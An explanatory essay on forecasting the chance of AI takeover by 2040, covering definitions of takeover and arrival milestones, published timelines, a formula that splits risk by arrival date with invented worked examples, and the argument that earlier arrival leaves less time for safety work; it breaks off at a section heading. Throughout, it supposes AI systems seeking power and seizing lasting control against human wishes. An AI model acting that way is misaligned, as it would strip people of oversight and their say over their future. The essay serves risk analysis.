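# AI takeover risk by 2040 and the date at which transformative AI arrives

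## What a forecast of takeover by 2040 asks

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. A forecast of takeover by 2040 is the probability that this happens no later than 2040, the horizon year.

No AI takeover has ever happened, so forecasters have no past rate to go by. Instead, they usually estimate when AI will reach a milestone, meaning a level of capability that would transform the world, and how likely takeover is if it does. Reaching the milestone is called "arrival". Both estimates depend heavily on wording. Two people who expect much the same future can give very different numbers for "AI risk" if one means extinction by 2100 and the other means loss of control by 2036.

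### Takeover, extinction and existential catastrophe

A takeover need not kill anyone. AI systems could run the world while people live on with no real say in it. Extinction means that every human dies. An existential catastrophe from AI includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential, meaning the good future that people could otherwise have had.

These outcomes overlap but are not the same. Terrorists might use AI to engineer a pandemic that ends humanity, without any AI system holding power. If a government used AI to entrench itself forever, that would be an existential catastrophe on many accounts, but people would still be in charge. A takeover by AI systems that kept most human values might not be a catastrophe.

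Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, estimates that if AI took over, about half of the people now living would die and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years, and he excludes cases in which humans knowingly choose to go extinct. He thinks most of the deaths would come within a few years, though full extinction could take considerably longer. A forecaster who accepts his 25% estimate and gives takeover a 20% chance would therefore give extinction through takeover only a 5% chance, and that extinction could come long after 2040.

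Surveys often combine several of these outcomes in one question. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the study of such risks, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Those who expected AI to arrive sooner tended to give somewhat higher risks. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but did not think disempowerment would necessarily make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences kept a major influence. A third was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation, which involves no takeover. The 25% is therefore a poor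 estimate of the risk of takeover. It also covers a longer period, and it comes from people who work on these risks, most of whom had already concluded that they are serious.

The phrase "losing control" is just as loose. In November 2026 Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, wrote that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes a reply from an OpenAI employee who found such phrases confusing, because some people use them as a euphemism for total extinction and others for something like a gradual loss of influence. Mowshowitz distinguishes several dates, including when human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice (the point of no return), when AI systems are visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead. The distinction matters for a forecast with a cutoff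 year, because if AI systems gained lasting control in 2039, the takeover would count as one by 2040 even if nobody noticed until 2043.

### What counts as arrival

The milestones in current use describe very different levels of AI capability. One of the lowest is the automated coder, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than give up AI assistance. The AI Futures Project places the superhuman AI researcher above it, at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is higher still. It is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The highest milestone is superintelligence, the usual name for AI far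 beyond human ability.

"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, has no fixed place on this ladder. The Summit's organisers defined it as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not employers make the switch. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing expert panel, requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has separate questions for a "weakly general" AI and for the "first general AI system". The weak version must pass a set of tests in language, mathematics and game playing. The stronger one adds a long adversarial conversation test and assembling a model car.

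A milestone that requires everything another milestone does, and more, cannot be reached before it. Its probability by any given year is therefore the same or lower, and its median date the same or later. One Summit respondent said their dates would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs, because robots were the limiting factor.

The effect on risk takes a little more working out. Write A for the easier milestone, B for the harder one and T for a takeover at any time. Then:

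P(T | A) = P(B | A) × P(T | B) + P(not B | A) × P(T | A, not B)

The left side, the chance of takeover given that A arrives, is an average over worlds in which AI goes on to reach B and worlds in which progress stalls before B. Suppose, for illustration, that automated coders lead to superintelligence 60% of the time, that takeover follows superintelligence in 30% of cases, and that takeover happens in 2% of the stalled worlds. The risk given an automated coder is then 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 18.8%, against 30% given superintelligence. The risk is higher given the harder milestone because that average leaves out the stalled worlds, most of which are safe.

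This usually holds, but not always, since a milestone can be harder in ways that have little to do with power. AI might become able to seize control of a country well before it could replace barbers and builders, in which case some of the danger would come before "arrival". Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University and author of *The Precipice*, avoids the problem by including the danger in his definition. In July 2026 he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he forecasts "transformative AI", meaning systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the pace of science and technology. He describes their arrival as the deadline for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

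### When forecasters expect arrival

The AI Futures Project's newest forecasts give some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave two median dates for the arrival of automated coders: mid-2028 from Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, and mid-2030 from Lifland. In August the project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly, and Brendan Halstead, its third forecaster, gave a 60% chance of automated coders by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

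Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a similarly early forecast in an interview published on 16 November 2026. According to Head Topics' Japanese report *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*, he sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues at its current pace.

The Metaculus figures below come from the site's list of AGI questions, as of July 2026. The expert panel's figures come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of prediction.

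| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | April 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 (Halstead), if progress is as fast as technically feasible | August 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
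| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition | November 2026 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About one-third within a year, at the present pace | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Summit attendees (59) | Automation of over 90% of 2025 job roles | Median 2033 for a 50% chance, 2030 for a 25% chance | February 2026 |
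| Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical occupations | 80% before 2100 (experts); if so, median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) | April–May 2026 |

Several rows are conditional forecasts, and the conditions are easy to omit when quoting them. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A forecast of takeover by 2040 can't simply assume that, so anyone who thinks governments or companies may impose a slowdown should expect later dates. The expert panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the panel's median answers, 0.8 × 0.5, gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the panel's overall median is later than 2050.

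The dates in the right-hand column also matter, because the April and August figures for automated coders are already out of date. It would be incoherent to expect AI to replace all researchers in 2027 but programmers only in 2030. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, published a report on 5 November, between those figures and the newer forecast. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They estimated that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't have surprised them, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

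Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic redacted that report's most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check its central estimate. OpenAI published richer data on its own models the same month and found only a small increase in their rate of progress on a similar measure. Lifland and colleagues did not rely on METR's number alone, and their methods put the arrival of a superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028, but several of the inputs also come from Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

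Forecasters often extrapolate from the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that such tests favour clear-cut tasks that a program can grade, and that real work is messier. He finds that on OpenAI's internal research tasks, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario or the benchmark trend implied. This is good evidence against predicting dates directly from benchmark trends, but it does not provide an alternative date or rule out a jump once AI can do all of AI research.

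Ord's median of 2038 rests partly on uncertainty about AI research and partly on AI's lack of job experience. Progress may come mainly from many small improvements, which current models might manage, or it may need rare creative ideas, which they have not yet shown they can produce. Even a superintelligence trained in a data centre might resemble a brilliant new graduate, with no knowledge of how a particular company or newspaper works. Ord guesses that reaching senior-level performance could take another six months to 20 years, depending on the job. If so, superintelligence could come years before most jobs are automated, and an estimate of when the danger begins would depend heavily on which of those two dates it used. A median of 2038 also leaves room for a good deal of probability on the next few years. Ord spoke four months before the METR report, and even then he could not rule out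 transformative AI within nine months.

### Takeover by 2040 and takeover ever

A probability of takeover also needs an end date. In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years, or by 2036, at about 35%. A takeover by 2036 is also a takeover by 2040 and a takeover at some time, so his probability for each of those must be at least 35%. His figure for 2040 would be 0.35 + 0.65 × q, where q is the chance of a takeover in the four extra years if none has happened before them. If q were 10%, the total would be 41.5%. He did not give q, so his figure for 2040 can't be calculated.

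The probability that AI ever takes over is the probability that it does so by 2040 plus the probability that it first does so after 2040, either because transformative AI arrives late or because it arrives early and takes control only much later. Some of the best-known estimates have no end date. In an interview before his November update, reported in Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029 and about a 70% chance that the present course ends in a catastrophe such as human extinction. The 70% figure has no date, so the share of it that falls before 2040 is unknown.

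Two forecasters can agree about how dangerous transformative AI is and still give different risks of takeover by 2040, because they disagree about when it will arrive. Suppose both think its arrival has a 30% chance of leading to takeover, whatever the date, and that any takeover would happen immediately. If one gives arrival by 2040 a 90% chance and the other 50%, their risks of takeover by 2040 are 27% and 15%. Early arrival would mean a higher chance of takeover ever happening only if the 30% were higher for earlier dates. Even then, speeding up AI might not increase the risk, because early and late arrival may differ in danger for reasons that changing the date would not affect.

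## Splitting the risk by arrival date

The two forecasters who put the chance of takeover by 2040 at 27% and 15% were easy to compare because each used one figure for the danger and assumed takeover would immediately follow arrival. Someone who thinks the danger depends on when AI arrives, or that a takeover might take years, has to work out how much risk each possible arrival date contributes and add up the results, instead of doing a single multiplication.

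### The formula

Suppose that a takeover can happen only after AI has reached the chosen milestone. AI reaches it for the first time only once, so every takeover by 2040 belongs to exactly one arrival year, t. The probability of takeover by 2040 is therefore a sum over the years up to 2040:

P(takeover by 2040) = Σ P(arrival in t and takeover by 2040)

Each term in the sum is the probability of arrival in that year, times the probability of takeover by 2040 given arrival in that year:

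P(arrival in t and takeover by 2040) = P(arrival in t) × P(takeover by 2040 | arrival in t)

The last factor still mixes two questions: whether AI ever takes over after arriving in year t, and whether it does so soon enough to count. Write q(t) for the probability that takeover ever happens, given arrival in year t. The lag is the time from arrival to takeover in the worlds where takeover happens, and an arrival in year t leaves 2040 − t years for it. So:

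P(takeover by 2040 | arrival in t) = q(t) × P(lag ≤ 2040 − t)

Putting the pieces together gives the formula:

P(takeover by 2040) = Σ P(arrival in t) × q(t) × P(lag ≤ 2040 − t), for t up to 2040

The probabilities of arrival in each year make up the forecaster's arrival distribution, and q, drawn as a function of t, is the conditional risk curve. A forecaster who prefers exact dates to whole years can replace the sum with an integral. To get the probability that AI ever takes over, drop the lag factor and carry the sum on past 2040:

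P(takeover ever) = Σ P(arrival in t) × q(t), for all t

The lag between arrival and takeover may also depend on the arrival date. A forecaster who expects a shorter lag after a late arrival than after an early one needs a separate lag distribution for each arrival date t.

### Takeovers that come before arrival

The formula leaves out any takeover that happens before AI reaches the milestone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) does the same, using a decision tree in which AI poses no existential risk if transformative AI fails to arrive within the chosen period. The paper defines transformative AI as AI that performs every economically valuable task better than humans. An AI that was superb at hacking, strategy and persuasion but worse than humans at nursing would not meet this definition, yet it could still be dangerous. With a milestone this high, the total risk needs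 an extra term for takeovers that happen before AI reaches it.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a rough correction for cases of this kind. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, multiplies six probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it, and gets about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Arrival comes first in the chain: he gives a 65% chance that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them. He points out that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, for instance if less capable systems sought power. He therefore treats the product as a lower bound and would add perhaps one or two percentage points. (In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.)

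A lower milestone removes much of this problem, but the definition of "takeover" also matters. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to plan around is the point of no return, which could come years before anyone deploys superhuman AI. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals will soon build and release their own. Takeover might still be years away, but it is already too late to prevent. In another, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously.

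A forecaster who counts the point of no return as takeover would have to allow negative lags, and the formula would miss some of the risk. If takeover means that AI systems hold lasting control, neither example is a takeover yet, and the lag continues until AI systems have that control.

### How long a takeover might take

Forecasts of the time between two levels of AI capability give some idea of the lag. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates the gap between AI that can handle 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human geniuses in nine fields out of ten. It gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under one year, a 50% chance of under four years and a 75% chance of under ten.

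Suppose that arrival means AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and that takeover requires AI smarter than the geniuses. The chance that AI capable of takeover would exist by the end of 2040 would then be 50% if arrival came at the start of 2037, and 75% if it came at the start of 2031. A takeover would take further time, so these figures look like upper limits on the lag factor.

The formula depends on the lag in worlds where takeover happens. If rapid progress makes takeover more likely, those worlds will tend to have shorter lags than the rest, and the lag factor could be above 50% or 75%.

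*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a much faster case from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI goes from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. In the paper's model, capability rises slowly for a year and then accelerates. The danger rises steeply with capability, so most of the risk falls in the last few months. An automated coder in January 2036 would leave plenty of time for a takeover by 2040, but one in January 2040 would leave about a year, nearly all of it in the slow early period.

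The 18-month scenario starts with an automated coder, which is probably a lower starting point than Astral Codex Ten's AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It ends with top-expert-dominating AI, which is roughly as capable as Astral Codex Ten's end point, AI smarter than the geniuses. The scenario therefore covers a larger increase in capability in less than half of Astral Codex Ten's median time. But it describes what happens if development continues at full speed, whereas Astral Codex Ten's figures are a forecast.

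Choosing a lower milestone brings arrival forward, lengthens the lag and lowers q. If the forecaster is consistent and takeover can't come before either milestone, these changes cancel out, because the probability of takeover by 2040 doesn't depend on which milestone the forecaster chooses. Mixing milestones causes errors. In the earlier illustration, the risk was 18.8% given an automated coder and 30% given superintelligence. Someone who thought an automated coder 90% likely by 2040 and multiplied by 30% would get 27%. Multiplying by 18.8% instead gives about 17%, before allowing for the lag.

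### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented for a forecaster whose milestone is top-expert-dominating AI and who thinks takeover is more likely the sooner that AI arrives. The last two columns give the product of the factors in each row, first without the lag factor and then with it.

| Arrival | Probability of arrival | q | Share of takeovers completed by 2040 | Contribution to takeover ever | Contribution to takeover by 2040 |
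|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–30 | 20% | 40% | 95% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 2031–35 | 20% | 30% | 85% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| 2036–40 | 15% | 20% | 40% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| After 2040 | 45% | 10% | 0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 21.5% | 13.9% |

This forecaster gives AI a 21.5% chance of ever taking over. Cases where transformative AI arrives by 2040 account for 17.0 percentage points of that. The risk of takeover by 2040 is lower, at 13.9%, because takeover may not immediately follow arrival. The 3.1-point difference is the chance that AI arrives by 2040 but takes over after 2040.

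The shares in the fourth column correspond to an average lag of about four years between arrival and takeover. This can be checked with a simple model in which arrival dates fall evenly within each period and AI that is going to take over has the same chance of doing so in each year after arrival. With an average lag of four years, the model gives shares of 95%, 84% and 43%, and the total is still 13.9%. The total would be about 16% with an average lag of one year and about 9% with ten. Lengthening the lag from one year to ten therefore cuts the total almost in half, even if the forecaster's view of when AI will arrive and how dangerous it is stays the same.

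Most of the reduction in risk comes from late arrivals. If transformative AI arrives in 2027–30, at least ten years remain, and even a slow takeover will usually be complete by 2040. If it arrives in 2039, the lag between arrival and takeover may determine whether the takeover is complete by 2040.

### What changes when arrival moves earlier

Suppose new evidence leads the forecaster to move 20 percentage points of probability from the years after 2040 to earlier periods, 15 to 2027–30 and 5 to 2031–35. The arrival distribution becomes 35% for 2027–30, 25% for 2031–35, 15% for 2036–40 and 25% for after 2040. The probability of takeover by 2040 rises from 13.9% to 20.9%.

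Earlier arrival can raise this figure in three ways:

- More of the arrival distribution falls before 2040, so more worlds could contain a takeover by then.
- AI that arrives before 2040 does so with more years to spare, so more takeovers finish in time.
- The danger itself may be higher for earlier arrival, if q slopes downward.

Only the last of these requires early AI to be more dangerous than late AI. To see how large an effect the others can have on their own, we can replace the sloping curve with a flat one at 21.5%, the forecaster's average.

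| | Original arrival dates | Earlier arrival dates |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by 2040, with q falling from 40% to 10% | 13.9% | 20.9% |
| Takeover by 2040, with q flat at 21.5% | 9.0% | 13.0% |
| Takeover ever, with q falling from 40% to 10% | 21.5% | 27.0% |
| Takeover ever, with q flat at 21.5% | 21.5% | 21.5% |

With the flat curve, the probability of takeover by 2040 still rises by four percentage points. About 3.3 of those points come from the rise in the chance of arrival by 2040 from 55% to 75%. The other 0.7 comes from the extra time for a takeover to finish. Among takeovers that follow arrival by 2040, the share completed by 2040 rises from 76% to 81%. With the sloping curve, the probability of takeover by 2040 rises by seven points, because the probability of arrival shifts into periods where q is 40% or 30%, well above the average.

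The bottom row stays at 21.5% because, with a flat q, the forecaster has moved some takeovers from after 2040 to before it without adding any.

It is hard to tell from a forecaster's 2040 figures alone whether they think early AI is more dangerous. A forecaster with a flat curve at 33.1% would also start at 13.9%, and the same change in arrival dates would raise that figure to 20.0%, almost as high as the 20.9% from the sloping curve. The two forecasters would differ much more on the risk of takeover at any date, which would stay at 33.1% with the flat curve but rise from 21.5% to 27.0% with the sloping one.

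The forecaster should expect that last rise on learning that AI will probably arrive sooner. Deliberately bringing arrival forward would have the same effect only if risk varies with arrival date because of the timing itself, for example because earlier arrival leaves less time for safety work.

### Why multiplying the averages goes wrong

If we still ignore the lag, the risk of AI takeover by 2040 in the original example is 17.0%. Multiplying the chance that AI arrives by 2040 by the overall chance that it takes over once it has arrived understates the risk here, giving 55% × 21.5%, or 11.8%.

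The shortcut fails because the 21.5% is an average over all arrival dates, including those after 2040, for which q is only 10%. Late arrivals can't cause a takeover by 2040, so the average should exclude their lower risk. Among arrivals by 2040, the average risk is 17.0 ÷ 55, or 30.9%, and multiplying that by 55% gives the correct answer of 17.0%.

The size of the error has a standard name in statistics. Let A equal 1 if AI arrives by 2040 and 0 if it doesn't. Ignoring the lag, the probability of takeover by 2040 is the average of A × q over all arrival dates. For any two quantities,

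average of (A × q) = (average of A) × (average of q) + covariance of A and q

The covariance measures how much the two quantities move together. It is the average product of their differences from their own averages.

In the example, A averages 0.55, so it is 0.45 above average for arrivals by 2040 and 0.55 below average for later ones. Compared with its average of 21.5%, q is 18.5 points higher in 2027–30, 8.5 higher in 2031–35, 1.5 lower in 2036–40 and 11.5 lower after 2040. Weighting each period by its probability gives the covariance in percentage points:

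0.20 × 0.45 × 18.5 + 0.20 × 0.45 × 8.5 + 0.15 × 0.45 × (−1.5) + 0.45 × (−0.55) × (−11.5) = 5.175

The gap between the correct answer and the shortcut is 17.0 − 11.825, which is also 5.175.

There is a quicker way to get the same number. Write p for the probability of arrival by 2040, E for the average risk among arrivals by then, and L for the average risk among later arrivals. The correct answer is p × E. The shortcut uses the overall average, pE + (1 − p)L, in place of E. Subtracting one answer from the other leaves

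gap = p × (1 − p) × (E − L)

or 0.55 × 0.45 × 20.9 points in the example. If early arrival is more dangerous, the gap is positive and the shortcut gives too low a figure. If late arrival is more dangerous, the shortcut gives too high a figure.

Carlsmith's multiplication avoids this error in principle, because each of his probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises. But he warns that people may struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

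Carlsmith also encourages readers who disagree with his forecast of AI progress to replace his 65% with their own number. A reader who thought the systems 95% likely by 2070 would then raise the total from about 5.1% to 7.5%. This works only if the other five probabilities would stay the same. One of them is a 40% chance that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive enough to use. In explaining it, he says that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for. A reader who is at 95% because they expect such systems by 2030 is assuming much less time for that progress, so they probably shouldn't use his 40%.

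Putting a probability of arrival by 2040 into Carlsmith's calculation would not give the risk by 2040, because his later premises allow AI systems until 2070 to seek power and succeed. Ending the period in 2040 would remove much of that time, which lowers the risk. It would also exclude later arrivals, which raises the average risk if AI that arrives early is more dangerous. His numbers don't determine which effect is larger.

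Growiec and Prettner's formula needs the same care. It has four inputs: p₁, the chance that transformative AI arrives within the period; p₂, the chance that it takes over if it arrives; p₃, the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing if it takes over; and p₄, the chance that an AI with good goals at first can't correct them when they later go wrong. The probability of doom, by which they mean human extinction or permanent disempowerment, is

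p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting all four to 50% gives about 19%. Changing the period from this century to the years before 2040 changes p₁. p₂, p₃ and p₄ stay the same only if arrival by 2040 and arrival later in the century are equally dangerous, and even then some of the harm may come after 2040. The economists allow for such delays, and say that anyone putting numbers into the formula must also choose a time limit for the threat. Their p₂ also counts cases where people willingly hand decisions to AI, so p₁ × p₂ is not the probability of a takeover against human wishes.

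A group's separate forecasts can lead to the same mistake. Eleven members of Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group whose founders recruited people with strong track records, together gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived by 2070. By AGI they meant AI with effects as profound as those of cheap AI that could fully replace human labour.

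Multiplying the two figures gives about 12%, but this isn't necessarily the risk by 2042, because the 38% covers every arrival date up to 2070. If the members thought that earlier AGI was more dangerous, 12% is too low for the risk of catastrophe from AGI that arrives by 2042. It could still be too high for the risk of a catastrophe happening by 2042, because the question set no end date for catastrophes.

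The group also put misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. Unlike the 38% risk from AI, this figure allows for the chance that transformative AI never comes. Dividing it by the group's 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100 gives a conditional risk of about 31%. That would make takeover roughly four-fifths of the risk from AI, rather than the two-thirds found without this adjustment. The comparison is loose because the two questions had different deadlines and slightly different conditions.

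### Correlation without any effect of time

The covariance can arise even if the arrival date doesn't affect the chance of takeover. Suppose a forecaster thinks two views of AI are equally likely to be right. On the "powerful AI" view, current methods lead quickly to systems that are very hard to control. Superintelligence has a 90% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 40% chance of taking over, regardless of when it arrives. On the "ordinary technology" view, progress is slower and control is easier, so the chance of arrival by 2040 is 30% and the chance of takeover is 5%, also regardless of the arrival date. This example ignores the lag.

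If the powerful AI view is right, the risk of takeover by 2040 is 90% × 40%, or 36%. If the ordinary technology view is right, it is 30% × 5%, or 1.5%. The forecaster's overall probability is the average, 18.75%. Averaging the inputs first gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2040 and a 22.5% risk of takeover if it arrives, and multiplying those gives 13.5%. The gap of 5.25 points is about as large as in the four-period example, even though timing has no effect on danger in either view.

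The forecaster's overall conditional risk curve slopes steeply downward, even though the curve within each view is flat, because the arrival date is evidence about which view is right. If superintelligence arrives by 2040, the powerful AI view becomes 75% likely, and the risk of takeover is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 5%, or about 31%. If it arrives after 2040, the probability of the powerful AI view falls to 12.5%, and the risk is about 9%.

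Reading that slope as an effect of time would lead policymakers to overestimate how much delay reduces risk. If a treaty delayed superintelligence until after 2040 on either view, and changed nothing else, takeover by 2040 would become impossible. But the chance of takeover ever happening would still be 40% on one view and 5% on the other, or 22.5% overall, because a delay caused by a treaty would not be evidence for the safer view. Someone who looked only at the combined curve might expect the treaty to reduce the risk to 9%.

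Estimates from the Samotsvety forecasting group show some signs of this pattern. Five of its eleven members had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, before they joined. Those five put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 26%, compared with 32% for the whole group, and the chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070 at 23%, compared with 38%. But five people is a very small sample, and the pattern disappears over a longer period. The five gave transformative AI by 2100 a slightly higher chance than the whole group did, 86% compared with 81%, but gave takeover a lower one.

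The safest way to combine forecasts from several people, or several views held by one person, is to do the whole calculation within each view and then average the results. Samotsvety combined the answers to each question separately, dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. This is a reasonable way to summarise the answers to one question, but multiplying two such summaries may not match what the members would have said about the combined event.

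A forecaster may think that early arrival would increase the risk by leaving less time to prepare, and also that it would be evidence that AI is hard to control. The formula gives the correct probability of takeover by 2040 in either case, because it uses only the risk for each arrival date, not the reason for that risk. The distinction matters when predicting how changing the arrival date would affect the risk.

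### When the shortcut is harmless

If the lag is short, multiplying the averages introduces little error when q is nearly the same for arrivals before and after 2040, or when arrival by 2040 is almost certain. If a forecaster is 95% sure of arrival by 2040 and thinks arrival by then carries a takeover risk 20 percentage points higher than later arrival does, the error is 0.95 × 0.05 × 20, or 0.95 percentage points.

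For a given difference in danger, the gap is largest when the chance of arrival by 2040 is 50%. With the same 20-point difference, the gap is then five points. Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI puts his probability close to 50%, so the shortcut could mislead him badly if he thought early arrival much more dangerous. The error would be far smaller for someone nearly certain of arrival by 2030.

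When arrival by 2040 is very unlikely, the gap is small in percentage points but can be large compared with the risk itself. Suppose the chance of arrival by 2040 is 5%, and q is 30% for arrivals by then and 10% for later ones. The correct answer is 1.5%, but the shortcut gives 0.55%, just over a third of that. Someone who expects transformative AI late in the century could underestimate the near-term risk this way without noticing, because both numbers look small.

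The shortcut can also come close to the correct answer by chance, when its errors partly cancel. In the four-period example it gave 11.8%, while the full calculation with the lag gave 13.9%. Ignoring the correlation lowered the estimate by 5.2 points, and ignoring the lag raised it by 3.1 points. With an average lag of one year instead of four, the correct answer would be about 16%, but the shortcut would still give 11.8%. A forecaster can avoid the problem by directly estimating the risk given arrival by 2040, then estimating what share of those takeovers would happen by the end of 2040.

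## The argument that earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare

Besides being evidence that AI is hard to control, early arrival might itself make takeover more likely. The usual explanation is a lack of preparation, meaning the technical safety work, institutions and understanding in place when transformative AI arrives. The argument has four premises:

1. The earlier transformative AI arrives, the fewer years people have before it.
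2. Preparation accumulates over those years.
3. More preparation makes takeover less likely.
4. Nothing else that varies with the arrival date cancels the benefit.

If all four premises are true, earlier arrival would raise the chance that AI ever takes over, as well as the chance that it does so by 2040. The last premise depends on separate questions, such as how fast AI improves after arrival and who builds it.

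### Counting the years

The earlier transformative AI arrives, the fewer years people have to prepare beforehand. From late 2026, arrival at the end of 2028 leaves about two years, and arrival at the end of 2036 leaves about ten. But people can keep preparing after arrival for as long as they can still prevent a takeover, so earlier arrival doesn't always leave less time in total. If AI could replace human AI researchers in 2028 but took six more years to become capable of takeover, people would have until 2034. If it reached the same milestone in 2032 and became capable of takeover a year later, they would have only until 2033.

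Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published what it describes as a rough research note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). The note compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 case, Forethought expects rapid progress afterwards, with little time to use human-level AI for safety work before superintelligence. It thinks progress after automation would probably be slower in the later cases. If so, early arrival leaves people less time to prepare both before AI research is automated and afterwards.

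### How fast the safety field is growing

The field of AI safety has grown quickly, whether measured by people, papers or money. Its largest funder, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, gives its own figures in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from Manifund, a platform that also makes grants, lists a wider set of funders.

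| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff in technical safety | About 300 (2022) | About 600 (2025) |
| Full-time staff in policy, governance and advocacy | About 100 (2022) | About 500 (2025) |
| Safety's share of papers at the three main machine-learning conferences | 0.3% (2019) | 8.3% (2026, with one conference still to come) |
| Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million (2024) | Over $1 billion (2026, expected) |
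| Grants from all the funders on Manifund's list | About $570 million (2025) | About $1.85 billion (2026, expected) |

These figures are rough. The staff counts cover organisations known for safety work, so they miss many academics. The conference figures come from an AI model's reading of titles and abstracts. The totals in the bottom row add up Manifund's estimates, which count some money twice because some funders give through others.

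The field can also grow without producing more of the work most relevant to takeover. Of the 2,328 safety papers those conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Only nine were about control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if their goals are bad. Much control research appears elsewhere, but the difference is still large.

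Even so, extra years are more valuable if the amount of safety work done each year is growing. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has historically grown 10–25% a year and thinks a similar pace could continue for another 10 to 20 years. If annual safety work grew at that rate, ten years would produce about five to nine times as much work as three years.

Preparation may not continue at its 2026 pace, however, if transformative AI arrives late. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025, and it is hurrying partly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Donors who stopped believing that might give less. Much of the field's wealth also comes from investments in AI companies, whose value could crash if progress stalled. The growth figures for 2026 therefore probably overstate how much preparation each year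 would add if transformative AI arrived in 2045.

### What money cannot speed up

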